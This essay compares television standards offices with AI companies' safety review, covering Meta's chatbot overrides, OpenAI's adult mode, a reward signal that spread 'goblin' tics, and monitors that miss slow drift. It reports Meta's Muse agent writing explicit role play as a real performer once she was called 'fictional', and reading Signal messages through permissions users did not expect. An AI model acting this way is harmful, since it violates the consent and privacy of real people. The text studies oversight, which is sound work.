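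The BBC had already classed the show as "high risk". Chortle's *Brand's calls cost BBC £150,000* (2009) quotes Ofcom's conclusion that the broadcaster had "ceded responsibility for managing some of that risk" to people who worked for the presenter. Nobody had to overrule a reviewer, because no reviewer was independent enough of Brand to object. In this respect the case resembles the quiz shows, where NBC took the producers' word that the contests were honest. The BBC had less excuse, since it had designed a form for this purpose and then broadcast the programmes without the signature.

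A stricter form would not have helped much, because the agent could have attended the course, signed on both dates and still judged the calls acceptable.

Brand resigned, and according to The Media Leader, so did Lesley Douglas, the controller of Radio 2, and Dave Barber, its head of compliance. The BBC suspended Ross for three months. The BBC Trust, which then governed the corporation, told managers to broadcast an apology, tighten editorial control of high-risk programmes and make sure staff followed the existing guidelines. Managers also addressed the fault directly with a rule, reported in The Independent's *BBC fined £150,000 over Brand's prank calls*, that presenters and their agents may no longer act as the executive producer responsible for compliance on the presenter's own show.

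The British arrangement had one clear advantage over the American one, which was that two bodies outside Radio 2 could demand an explanation, and Ofcom published its findings in enough detail for others to learn from. But neither body heard the programme before it aired, and Ofcom opened its inquiry after a newspaper campaign had brought in tens of thousands of complaints.

### "Mark decision"

AI companies seldom let outsiders see how they settle internal objections. Some of Meta's disputes became public in January 2026 because New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued the company over harm to children and obtained employees' messages through legal discovery. The fullest account is a Reuters report carried by DZRH News, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

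The messages are mostly from the first three months of 2024, when Meta was releasing companion chatbots. Some of its safety staff objected to companions built for romantic and sexual talk, especially where minors were involved. In January Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic companions portrayed as under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that Meta should block such companions because "it sexualizes minors".

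Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have sided with them on some points. In February an employee relayed that he did not want the companions to have sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that he did not think adults should have romances with underage characters. He apparently wanted looser rules on other points. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship".

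The clearest report of an override concerns parental controls, which two employees discussed in March after Zuckerberg had rejected them. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision". The employees also mentioned work on romantic chatbots that would be available to users under 18.

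Meta disputes the state's account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage companions for romance. The filing cites no message or memo that Zuckerberg wrote.

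Stone's defence fits the February message but doesn't address the parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a further statement in which Meta said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. But the staff had asked for parents to be able to stop these chats, not only to know about them.

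The phrase "Mark decision" overstates the evidence about Zuckerberg. An employee was repeating the product leaders' account of what the chief executive had decided. The leaders may have reported him accurately, or they may have stretched a general remark about being less restrictive into a ruling on parental controls. A safety employee two or three levels down would have had no easy way to check. Requiring a written override would have protected the staff from a product manager who falsely claimed the chief executive's authority, and would have protected Zuckerberg if he never made that ruling.

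Even when he and the safety staff apparently agreed, their agreement did not determine what the product did. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and would engage in sexual role play with users of any age. Reuters then exposed the standards document that permitted romantic talk with children.

Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, had foreseen the result. In an email in the filing, he worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for" and mentioned the "inevitable societal backlash". Clegg was among the most senior people at the company, so lack of rank does not explain why his objection failed. In October 2025 Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters, and the following January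 it suspended teenagers' access to them until the controls were ready, nearly two years after the staff had pushed for something similar.

### OpenAI's council and adult mode

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers in fields such as psychology, child development and human-computer interaction. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council's role was to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Some members had already helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of the arrangement in the announcement: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

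That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". The feature, which became known as adult mode, would have changed the persona more than most prompt edits do, because it would have let a character that already remembered its users and talked to them daily become a sexual partner in text.

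All eight members of the council warned against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They thought users might become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would gain access to adult mode. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot.

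OpenAI continued the work despite the council's unanimous objection. It was within its rights, since it had promised only to listen to the council. But a unanimous objection is the strongest an advisory body can make, and OpenAI did not have to answer it publicly or, as far as is known, give the council its reasons.

At one point OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would have misclassified some 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but the standard for sorting users in general is not obviously good enough for deciding who gets sexual conversations.

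In March 2026 OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, lists several pressures. Some employees could not reconcile the feature with the company's mission. Engineers had trouble getting models to write explicit material without also producing scenes of illegal acts. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything.

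Calling this a success for the council would be generous. The company ended up doing what the members wanted, and their warning may well have given employees and investors arguments to use. But the council's objection had not been enough while OpenAI was still spending money on the feature. According to The Next Web, the investors' objection may have been decisive. If so, the result depended on adult mode being a poor business. Had the expected revenue been ten times larger, the investors would have had much less reason to agree with the psychologists, even though the risk to a lonely or suicidal user would have been the same.

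Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president in charge of product policy, had also opposed adult mode. Her team writes the rules and safeguards for how people may use the company's products. She told colleagues that she was against the plan and did not think the company's protections against child exploitation material, or its means of keeping adult content from teenagers, were strong enough. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said that her leaving was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

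Landymore's article is openly suspicious of the official explanation but contains no evidence that settles the matter. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with coincidence, because someone whose job is to write safeguards will usually be objecting to something. But OpenAI alone decided whether to remove her, at a time when she was opposing one of its planned products. If the decision had needed the agreement of someone with no stake in adult mode, such as a committee of outside directors, OpenAI's denial would be easier to believe, and its other reviewers would have less reason to wonder whether she was removed for objecting.

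### The offices side by side

The table applies the five questions to each office. "Unknown" means that no public account has come to light.

| Office | Who appoints and removes the head? | Who sets the budget? | Who may override? | Are overrides recorded? | Who outside the product line sees the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, 1960–1990 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; the censor worked with the founder on standards questions | Unknown | Nobody routinely; the violence commission's staff read script notes |
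| CBS, 1960s | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for single notes; top executives could cancel a series | Unknown; editors recorded violent incidents | As at ABC |
| NBC, 1968 | Unknown | Unknown | The editor's supervisor heard appeals; above that, unknown | Unknown | As at ABC |
| BBC Radio 2, the Brand series, 2008 | Unknown; the executive producer came from Brand's agency | Unknown | Unclear, because nobody knew who had editorial oversight | The executive producer left the compliance forms unsigned | Ofcom and the BBC Trust, after the broadcast |
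| Meta's safety staff, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Zuckerberg, according to employees | Only informal messages and a meeting summary are public | New Mexico's attorney general, through a lawsuit |
| OpenAI's well-being council, 2025–26 | OpenAI chose the members; removal unknown | Unknown | OpenAI, which kept every decision | Unknown | Unknown; reporters learned of the vote |
| OpenAI's product policy team, 2026 | OpenAI dismissed the head | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

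The budget column is entirely blank, which is odd because this information is easy to disclose. A company could publish how many reviewers it has without revealing anything about an unreleased product.

As the last column shows, outsiders learned about each objection or failure through a presidential commission, a regulator's inquiry, a lawsuit or a leak. These methods are slow and mostly find cases that have already gone wrong. Nobody can tell from them how often an executive overruled a reviewer and turned out to be right, so they probably make overriding look more reckless than it is.

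Company lawyers may object to writing overrides down because a court can order the company to hand over the file. But Meta does not appear to have kept a formal record of the decision on parental controls, and the attorney general obtained the employees' messages anyway. Stone argued that the state had chosen the messages selectively, but he had no signed decision to put beside them. If Zuckerberg had good reasons for refusing the controls, a page explaining them would have served Meta better than two words in someone else's message. Written overrides would also make executives with poor reasons read them over before signing.

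## What changes after approval

An approval, like an override, reflects someone's judgment of a product on one day. But a television series runs for years, and an AI persona changes each time the company retrains its underlying model. The content audiences see later depends on how often the company reviews the product again and, when it doesn't, on who complains.

### Trusting an established series

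Network editors eventually stopped checking every episode of established series. The Museum of Broadcast Communications attributes this to new owners, the rise of cable and a government less inclined to regulate.

An editor with too much to read has good reason to review selectively. After a season or two, a series has fixed characters and its writers know which jokes the editor will object to, so the editor will probably find more problems in a new series. But this assumes that the next episode will resemble the last ones, so gradual changes can go furthest in the programmes the network trusts most. A network could also tighten its review of an established show, as CBS did with the Smothers Brothers.

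Complaints filled some of the gap. Viewers' letters had led Stockton Helffrich to have NBC's female performers cover up, and ABC's affiliates could object to an episode before it aired. The affiliates were generally satisfied, according to the Museum. The most frequent complaints came from writers and producers, who thought the networks gave in too easily to their most conservative viewers.

Large enough scandals gave the standards offices more duties and more staff. The Museum's examples include Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, the congressional hearings on violence, and worries about early docudramas. A letter from the audience could change the next week's costumes, but people usually wrote about a programme they had just seen, so letters were a poor way to learn about something that had built up over fifty episodes.

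### What Nickelodeon approved

Dan Schneider made comedies for Nickelodeon, the American children's cable channel, for 24 years, including *Zoey 101*, *iCarly* and *Victorious*. The channel trusted him a great deal. When it ordered 13 episodes of a show that had no title, cast or pilot script, an executive explained the order by saying "It's Dan," according to a 2007 New York Times article cited in Valley News.

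In March 2024 the documentary series *Quiet on Set* collected scenes from Dan Schneider's Nickelodeon shows. Michigan Public's *'Quiet on Set' explores allegations of abuse, toxic behavior at Nickelodeon* (2024) describes the scenes as silly on the surface but full of troubling sexual innuendo performed by young actors. In a statement quoted by TooFab (2024), Schneider's representative responded that a network "standards and practices group read and ultimately approved every script" and that programming executives approved every episode, along with the costumes and make-up.

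Russell Hicks, a former president of content and production at Nickelodeon, had told Insider much the same. Both men had an interest in spreading the responsibility, as their accounts do, and no script notes from these shows seem to be public. But the claim is specific, and it comes from both those who gave the approvals and those who received them, so it is reasonable to accept that standards staff read the scripts. It is not known what they asked Schneider to change, or whether anyone overruled them. AllYourScreens quotes unnamed executives on his "increasingly belligerent" dealings with the network over matters that included script changes. The executives plainly disliked him, but their account suggests that somebody was asking for changes.

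People still dispute what the scenes mean. In a video after the documentary, Schneider said he wrote the jokes for children, who just found them funny. His representative said that Nickelodeon would have taken the scenes down if they were a real problem, and that they still air worldwide. That is weak evidence, because a network can keep airing an old episode without anyone there rewatching it.

Schneider has also called the documentary a "hit job" and sued its producers for defamation, according to *Dan Schneider Accuses ‘Quiet on Set’ Producers of Defamation in New Lawsuit*. The suit is about how they portrayed him, and a court could decide it without considering how well anyone had read the scripts. An internal investigation by Nickelodeon's parent company found evidence that he had verbally abused employees, according to Looper's *The Tragic Side Of Nickelodeon*. That finding concerns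 his conduct as a boss and doesn't settle the argument about the jokes.

### One script at a time

If Hicks and the representative are right that staff read every script, selective review cannot explain what happened at Nickelodeon. There may have been no pattern to find, or the reviewers may have seen one and not minded. They may also have missed it because they judged each script separately.

Suppose a scene with a possible double meaning is 1.5 times as likely to appear in a series whose writers often use double meanings as in one whose writers don't. One such scene is very weak evidence about the writers. Ten of them, if they are independent, are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely in the first kind of series, but a reader who considers each script in isolation never has stronger evidence than the 1.5 ratio from a single scene.

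The total is misleading, though, if it comes from searching hundreds of episodes and keeping the ten most suggestive moments, which is how people make compilations. Almost any long-running comedy would look worse this way. A fair count has to include the episodes with no suggestive moments. CBS's editors had counted violence in *The Wild Wild West* this way. Nickelodeon's staff could have kept a similar tally of double meanings, but nobody has said that they did.

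The reviewers may also have been answering a narrower question than the one people asked later. A standards office judges a programme by its effect on the audience. A double meaning that no child will understand can easily pass that test, and this is essentially how Schneider defends his jokes. Critics of the shows also ask what it was like for the young actors to perform them, which a script does not reveal. Alexa Nikolas, who acted in *Zoey 101*, told Insider about the filming of a scene in which slime hit a co-star of about 13 in the face. According to Nikolas, a boy in the cast made a sexual joke about how it looked, and that take went into the show. Programming executives presumably watched it without noticing the sexual meaning.

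Nickelodeon also had fewer people who might complain. As a cable channel, it had no affiliates with licences to protect, and its viewers were children. Looper says that compilations began to circulate online amid the Me Too movement, which took off in 2017, nine years after *Zoey 101* ended.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's goblins were a similar pattern, but harmless and much easier to count. The company took about four months after its first count to find a cause.

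In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking it for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

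OpenAI did not find the 175 percent rise in the word "goblin" especially alarming. The word appeared 2.75 times as often as before, but the company didn't publish the starting rate. If four answers in every 100,000 had contained the word before (an invented figure), eleven would have contained it afterwards, and few people would delay a product over that.

With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins. OpenAI looked at live traffic and found that most of them came from the Nerdy preset, which produced only a small share of responses. A trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly. The preset's instructions, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", among other things, partly explained the pattern. But the part OpenAI has published doesn't mention creatures, so a reviewer who read it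 could have predicted whimsical language, but probably not goblins specifically.

Because the habit had grown from one model to the next, staff suspected that training was causing it. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during training, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin." The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit. This figure measures how often the reward favored them, not by how much, but even a small difference in score can matter if training repeats it often enough.

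This explained the goblins in Nerdy, but the reward applied only when the preset was on, and people who had never chosen Nerdy were getting goblins too. So OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the preset's instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In invented numbers, if goblins rose from 1 to 3 percent of Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 0.01 to 0.03 percent of ordinary answers, which would still be far rarer but also a threefold increase.

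OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic, such as a goblin.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Staff reuse some of those answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns by imitating examples.
5. The model becomes still more comfortable with the tic and produces more of it.

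The fourth step matters most for a reviewer. Until then, the habit depends on a reward that someone can find and switch off. Afterwards, a model can also learn the habit from the examples, without the reward.

### Why retiring Nerdy was not enough

OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in mid-March. By the company's own figures, a third of the goblin mentions had come from the 97.5 percent of responses that didn't use Nerdy. This suggests that if everyone who had used Nerdy moved to another style and got goblins at the usual rate there, total mentions would fall to about 34 percent of their earlier level (33.3 ÷ 0.975). Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, one version of the model, did drop after the retirement.

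GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy preset, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without it. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause. When staff searched its fine-tuning examples, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

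OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the model mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these references. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins. Eliminating the underlying habit requires a model trained on cleaner data.

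A network that dropped a series could be sure no new episodes would follow. But when OpenAI dropped its Nerdy preset, some of the preset's manner had already passed to an unreleased model. A reviewer who had approved the preset in November and its removal in March would have been wrong to think that users would stop encountering that manner just because they could no longer select the preset.

### Muse and the "fictional" performer

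Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can answer email, book appointments and buy things for its users. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), published on launch day, 8 September, users can name their agent, create an avatar for it and customise how it communicates. Each user therefore finishes the persona after Meta has approved it.

Meta already knew that personas based on real people could cause problems. In August 2025 Reuters found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's platforms that used celebrities' names and likenesses without permission. TechCentral's *Meta created flirty chatbot of Taylor Swift without permission* (2025) reported that users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Meta conceded that the bots should not have produced sexual content, according to TechRound.

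On 12 November 2026 the technology site 404 Media published an investigation by Cole (2026), *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*. Fans had told Vanniall, an adult performer in New York, that they used chatbots to practise talking to her. She posed as one of these fans on Muse and asked about herself. It told her early on that Vanniall had publicly complained about Meta, which let Muse talk about sex while restricting real adults who did.

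Muse then agreed to play her at a convention where the fan hoped to meet her. When Vanniall asked that the character never refuse anything, Muse declined: "I won't set her up as someone who never says no to anything". She then suggested that it research what the performer would normally agree to, and Muse declined again because "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay."

Yet Muse created a "fictional" version of her that was otherwise identical. With what Cole calls light prompting, it produced an explicit role play in which the character said yes to everything and escalated each advance. The scene was set at a convention where a drunken fan had recently grabbed the real Vanniall and let go only when she threatened to call security. She had wanted to see whether Muse would discourage someone who behaved like that, but it encouraged him.

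The site's newsletter, Cole's *'Way more terrifying than I expected'* (2026), adds that the reporter tried the same thing and also found the results disturbing. Two people's tests can't show how often this happens, and Vanniall already had a grievance against Meta when she began, but neither of them needed a clever trick to get these results.

A reviewer who scored Muse's replies one by one would have given the two refusals full marks, since they show that Muse was following some rule about real people. Only someone who read the conversation from start to finish would see that the word "fictional" was enough to get around the rule. Nickelodeon's readers may have had a similar difficulty with a run of scripts, though a reviewer can read this whole conversation in one sitting.

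Meta is not known to have replied to these findings. It had defended sexual conversation in general a month earlier, after a Wired reporter got Muse to write explicit messages. 林 (2026) reports in *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* that the spokesman Daniel Roberts told the magazine that adults could choose such conversations, and that Meta did not block what he called lawful adult behaviour. Another spokesperson distinguished an adult's private chat from the promotion of sexual services on a social network. Neither statement covers a real person who has not agreed to take part.

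It is unclear whether Muse broke Meta's rules. Meta's known changes in 2025 concerned children, while Muse is only for adults, and Meta has not released its revised standards. Muse's terms forbid intimate images made without consent, but may not cover explicit text in a real person's voice. Still, in August 2025 Meta had treated sexual content from its celebrity bots as a fault. Fifteen months later, either that fault had returned in a new product, or Meta had changed its mind without telling the people Muse might imitate.

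### Who noticed, and how soon

Vanniall found out about the imitations from fans. A person whom a chatbot imitates cannot see the conversation, and the user who asked for the imitation has no reason to complain. Complaints are therefore unlikely to reveal this kind of fault, however many users there are.

Meta staff reported other faults in Muse. Paul (2026) drew on more than two dozen internal posts for the Reuters report *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, dated 18 November. Many of the posts came from a group where employees send problems to the team building the agent. One man's Muse, which usually sent him fishing weather and tides, one day added the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. A woman received a reminder to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not connected to Muse. A colleague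 found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents". He said many of the messages that looked like mixed-up accounts were hallucinations, or text the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to anyone. Roberts also said Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. But staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, helped Reuters reproduce Muse's access to Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. Muse had used permissions from its initial setup in a way users might not expect.

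Meta later added that employees often have different versions of Muse from the public's, according to *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026). That may explain some of the posts, but it doesn't explain the Signal problem, which people outside the company could reproduce. The difference is also a reason to worry about faults that only the public's version has, as Anthropic learned with Claude Code.

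The table compares how these faults were discovered. The last column gives either the time until somebody noticed the fault or the time until the company acted, because companies rarely publish both.

| Route | What it caught | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | GPT-4o's flattery | Three days from the start of the release to the first correction |
| User reports, then a word count | Overfamiliarity in GPT-5.1, and with it the first rise in goblins | Within the month; the cause took about four months |
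| Automated comparison of training answers | The reward behind the goblins | Found at once when staff looked, but they looked only in March |
| Staff reports before release | Goblins in GPT-5.5 | Immediately, but after the model had been trained |
| Staff reports after release | Muse's unwanted messages and its access to notifications | Within ten weeks of launch; outsiders could still reproduce the Signal access |
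| Tests by outsiders | Muse's sexual role play as a real person | Nine weeks after launch |
| Compilations online | Innuendo in Nickelodeon's comedies | About a decade |

Users were fastest to catch a fault when it was obvious and appeared in everyone's conversations, but they were worse at describing it precisely. They could complain that GPT-5.1 was too familiar without knowing about reward signals, but the complaint pointed to goblins only because one researcher had noticed them independently. Staff can describe a fault more exactly and know whom to tell. But a post in a feedback group cannot stop anything by itself, so they still depend on someone acting on what they report.

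Companies are sometimes slow to fix a fault after they learn of it. The Wall Street Journal gave Meta evidence in 2025 about a sexualised schoolgirl persona, which was still available two months later, according to TechSpot. Meta moved much faster in July 2026 with Muse Image, a tool that could turn the photos on public Instagram accounts into AI pictures unless their owners opted out. Meta had said the tool had "built-in protections" against sexual or defamatory images of real people, Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported. It removed the tool from Instagram three days after launch, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. The people whose photos could be used were able to find out about the tool, and they included the clients of a large talent agency.

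Automated monitoring did not raise the first alarm in any of these cases, partly because companies have little reason to publicize faults that their software catches early. But monitoring also has the same limit as OpenAI's evaluations, since no software could have reported a rise in mentions of goblins before someone had set it up to count them. xAI at least acknowledged the problem by promising a team of people to catch the bad answers that its automated systems missed.

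Even a monitor that counts the right thing can miss a slow change if it compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose it raises an alarm when a habit becomes 25 percent more common, and each of five releases makes the habit 20 percent more common. The alarm never sounds, though by the fifth release the habit is about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) as common as at the start. If the monitor instead compares each release with the last version that a person reviewed in full, the alarm sounds at the second release.

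## The outside pressure that sustains or weakens review

Comparing each release with the last fully reviewed version takes staff, and delaying a launch costs money. A company that pays for this is usually worried about somebody outside it. American broadcasters worried about affiliates, advertisers, Congress and the regulators who licensed stations. These pressures weakened at different times, so we can ask which of them kept the standards offices going.

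### Whom the networks had to satisfy

American law treated the airwaves as public property, and a station could use them only if it served "the public interest, convenience or necessity". Holt explains in *A History of Broadcast Regulations* that nobody ever defined that phrase clearly, but the FCC could still use it to refuse to renew a licence. Newton Minow, who became its chairman in 1961, threatened to take licences away from broadcasters who did not behave more responsibly towards their audiences.

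The FCC had authority over stations, not networks, and it seldom carried out such threats. But the networks owned stations in the largest cities and needed their affiliates everywhere else. Licences came up for renewal every three years, and a station that lost its licence could no longer sell airtime. An affiliate could also refuse a programme, as two did with *Maude*, which reduced the national audience the network had promised advertisers.

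Advertisers wanted inoffensive programmes, but they also used the standards office themselves. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, the office reviewed more than 50,000 commercial announcements a year, in about 70 product categories. In the early 1970s the FTC pushed advertisers to compare products openly, and the networks set up court-like procedures to settle the resulting disputes. By the mid-1980s at least a quarter of commercials named a competitor. Companies had good reason to want the network to step in when a rival disparaged their products, but they did not need script review in quite the same way.

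Congress had no direct say over programmes, but it controlled the FCC's budget, and in 1974 it used that power.

### The family viewing hour

That June the House Appropriations Committee ordered the FCC to report by 31 December on what it was doing to protect children from violent and obscene programmes. The committee had raised the subject five years in a row and now mentioned "punitive action". The next ten months are unusually well documented because writers and producers later sued, and the federal district court's opinion in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (C.D. Cal. 1976) quoted the networks' internal memos at length.

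Richard Wiley, the FCC's chairman, doubted that the commission could lawfully regulate such material. Because the FCC decided at licence renewal whether a station had served the public interest, his staff suggested that it could warn broadcasters by announcing what it thought the public interest required. Wiley preferred to press the networks in speeches and private meetings, a method known as "jawboning". In October he told broadcasters in Illinois that if they did not regulate themselves the government might have to act, "whether you like it or whether I like it".

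On 22 November Wiley met the heads of the three networks in his office. Arthur Taylor, the president of CBS, agreed that there was a problem but wanted a rule for the whole industry, because when CBS had once improved its children's programmes, the children had switched to independent stations showing the material it had dropped. Wiley suggested that the FCC could deal with those stations by adding questions about sex and violence to the licence renewal forms. David Adams of NBC described this in his notes as "some not very veiled threats". Five days later Adams advised NBC's president that a common policy would serve the network better than "driving the matter to regulatory action".

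The FCC's staff then met the heads of all three networks' standards offices on 10 and 11 December and discussed how a nine o'clock rule would affect particular shows. Wiley had told the staff not to give opinions on individual programmes. Some did anyway, but the networks took these as personal views. CBS had promised Wiley a statement of its principles, but its reviewers worked from experience, and the drafts contained little except platitudes.

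On 18 December the New York Times reported that Wiley might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage. CBS had been drafting a letter to him, but it addressed that day's draft to the head of the trade association's code board instead, which made the proposal look like the industry's own idea. In October the same board had turned down a request from Wiley's office for stronger language on violence. In April 1975 the association announced the family viewing policy, under which stations were to avoid entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience in the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it.

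### Two courts and no final answer

When CBS moved *All in the Family* out of the protected hours, its production company, Tandem, sued. The writers', directors' and actors' guilds also sued, as did several producers, including Danny Arnold and Susan Harris, who both fought ABC's censors over their own comedies.

In November 1976 the district court ruled for them on the main points. It held that Wiley's threats had violated the First Amendment and that the FCC had made policy without the public procedure the law requires. It also held that the networks had violated the First Amendment by enforcing the government's policy instead of exercising their own judgement.

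The court held that a broadcaster could still adopt the family hour, even at an official's suggestion, if the decision was really its own. It refused to make CBS move *All in the Family* back. The same policy could therefore be lawful at one network and unlawful at another, and viewers could not tell the difference from the schedule.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the judgment three years later, in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc* (1979), on the ground that the FCC should have considered the complaints first. The court did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. It doubted the finding that Wiley's pressure caused the policy and noted that governments had long relied on jawboning, but it allowed that the lower court might be right. The FCC took up the question in 1983 and found that Wiley had not coerced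 anyone, an unsurprising result given that it was judging its own former chairman.

The memos are still good evidence, whatever the law was. Adams was the most influential person at NBC on this subject, and he cited fear of regulation as a reason for going along. But NBC already scheduled family programmes in its opening slot, and Taylor had his own reasons for wanting a common rule. Wiley mostly obtained a public commitment to a practice that the networks could previously have dropped for the sake of ratings. NBC had hesitated because it did not want to lose that freedom.

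### How the Television Code ended

The association suspended the Television Code's programme standards after the 1976 ruling. The Code's advertising rules remained in force, but the Justice Department challenged them in an antitrust suit in 1979. It argued that limits on the number and length of commercials kept airtime scarce and therefore expensive. In 1982 a federal judge ruled against one of the rules, and the association agreed to abolish the limits under a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It gave up the rest of the Code in January 1983.

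The industry lost its common rulebook in an antitrust case because some of the rules restricted what its members sold, not because of anything to do with taste or characters. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, the networks were then solely responsible for review, under their own written standards. Taylor's difficulty remained, since a network with stricter standards than its competitors could still lose viewers to them. The Code had never fully solved this problem, because only a little over two-thirds of stations subscribed to it.

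### Did review shrink because the pressure did?

There is a good case that the outside pressure sustaining review at the American broadcast networks weakened in the 1980s. Mark Fowler, who took over the FCC in 1981, called television a "toaster with pictures" and largely abandoned the idea that broadcasters were trustees for the public. That same year, Congress lengthened television licences from three years to five. Cable reached about a fifth of homes in 1980 and more than half by 1990, while the three networks' share of the prime-time audience fell from roughly 90 percent to roughly 65 percent.

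The dates of the staff cuts fit this explanation only loosely. The Museum's estimate of at least 80 people in each department is for 1985, four years after Fowler arrived and two years after the Code ended. Even if Time was right that staffing peaked in the 1970s, the offices were still large in 1985.

The sharp cuts to reviewers came after the networks changed hands. In 1986 Capital Cities took over ABC, General Electric bought NBC's parent company, and Laurence Tisch gained control of CBS. By 1988 Time magazine was asking where the censors had gone. It is hard to say how deep the cuts were, because no reliable count of any one network's reviewers before and after them has been found. The new owners were also cutting elsewhere, including in news, so they may not have been singling out reviewers.

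Deregulation made the cuts safer for executives, though it probably did not cause them by itself. In 1974 an executive who halved the standards office would have had to explain the decision to affiliates with license renewals coming up and to an FCC chairman under orders from Congress. By 1987 few people outside the company were likely to ask for an explanation.

Cable offers a second test of the claim, because its channels faced different pressures. FX had advertisers but no broadcast licence, and its police drama *The Shield* contained material that a conventional network would have rejected. HBO had neither advertisers nor a licence, and *Oz* and *The Sopranos* went further. Content became less restrained as these pressures decreased, but HBO's subscribers were also paying for something unlike ordinary television, which pushed the channel towards less restrained content. Showtime, another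 subscription channel, toned down parts of the British series *Queer as Folk* for its American version, so some review evidently survives without a regulator or sponsor.

### The New Mexico verdict

A company that releases a chatbot in the United States needs no licence and has no affiliates. Lawsuits are the nearest equivalent source of pressure so far. The largest result involving child safety came in March 2026, when a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and ordered it to pay $375 million (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s threat to quit New Mexico*). That is $5,000 per violation, the most state law allows, but the total is less than Meta's average daily revenue in 2024.

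Chatbots seem to have played little or no part in the verdict. The state's lawsuit did bring to light the messages about Meta's companion chatbots and the "Mark decision". But the case started in 2023 with an undercover profile of a 13-year-old girl, which adults soon flooded with messages and solicitations. The claims Gioino describes are about adults exploiting children on Meta's platforms, misleading statements about safety, and addictive design. Jurors may have heard something about chatbots, but her account of the verdict doesn't connect the penalty to them. The verdict is therefore poor evidence that a company will have to pay for a badly designed persona.

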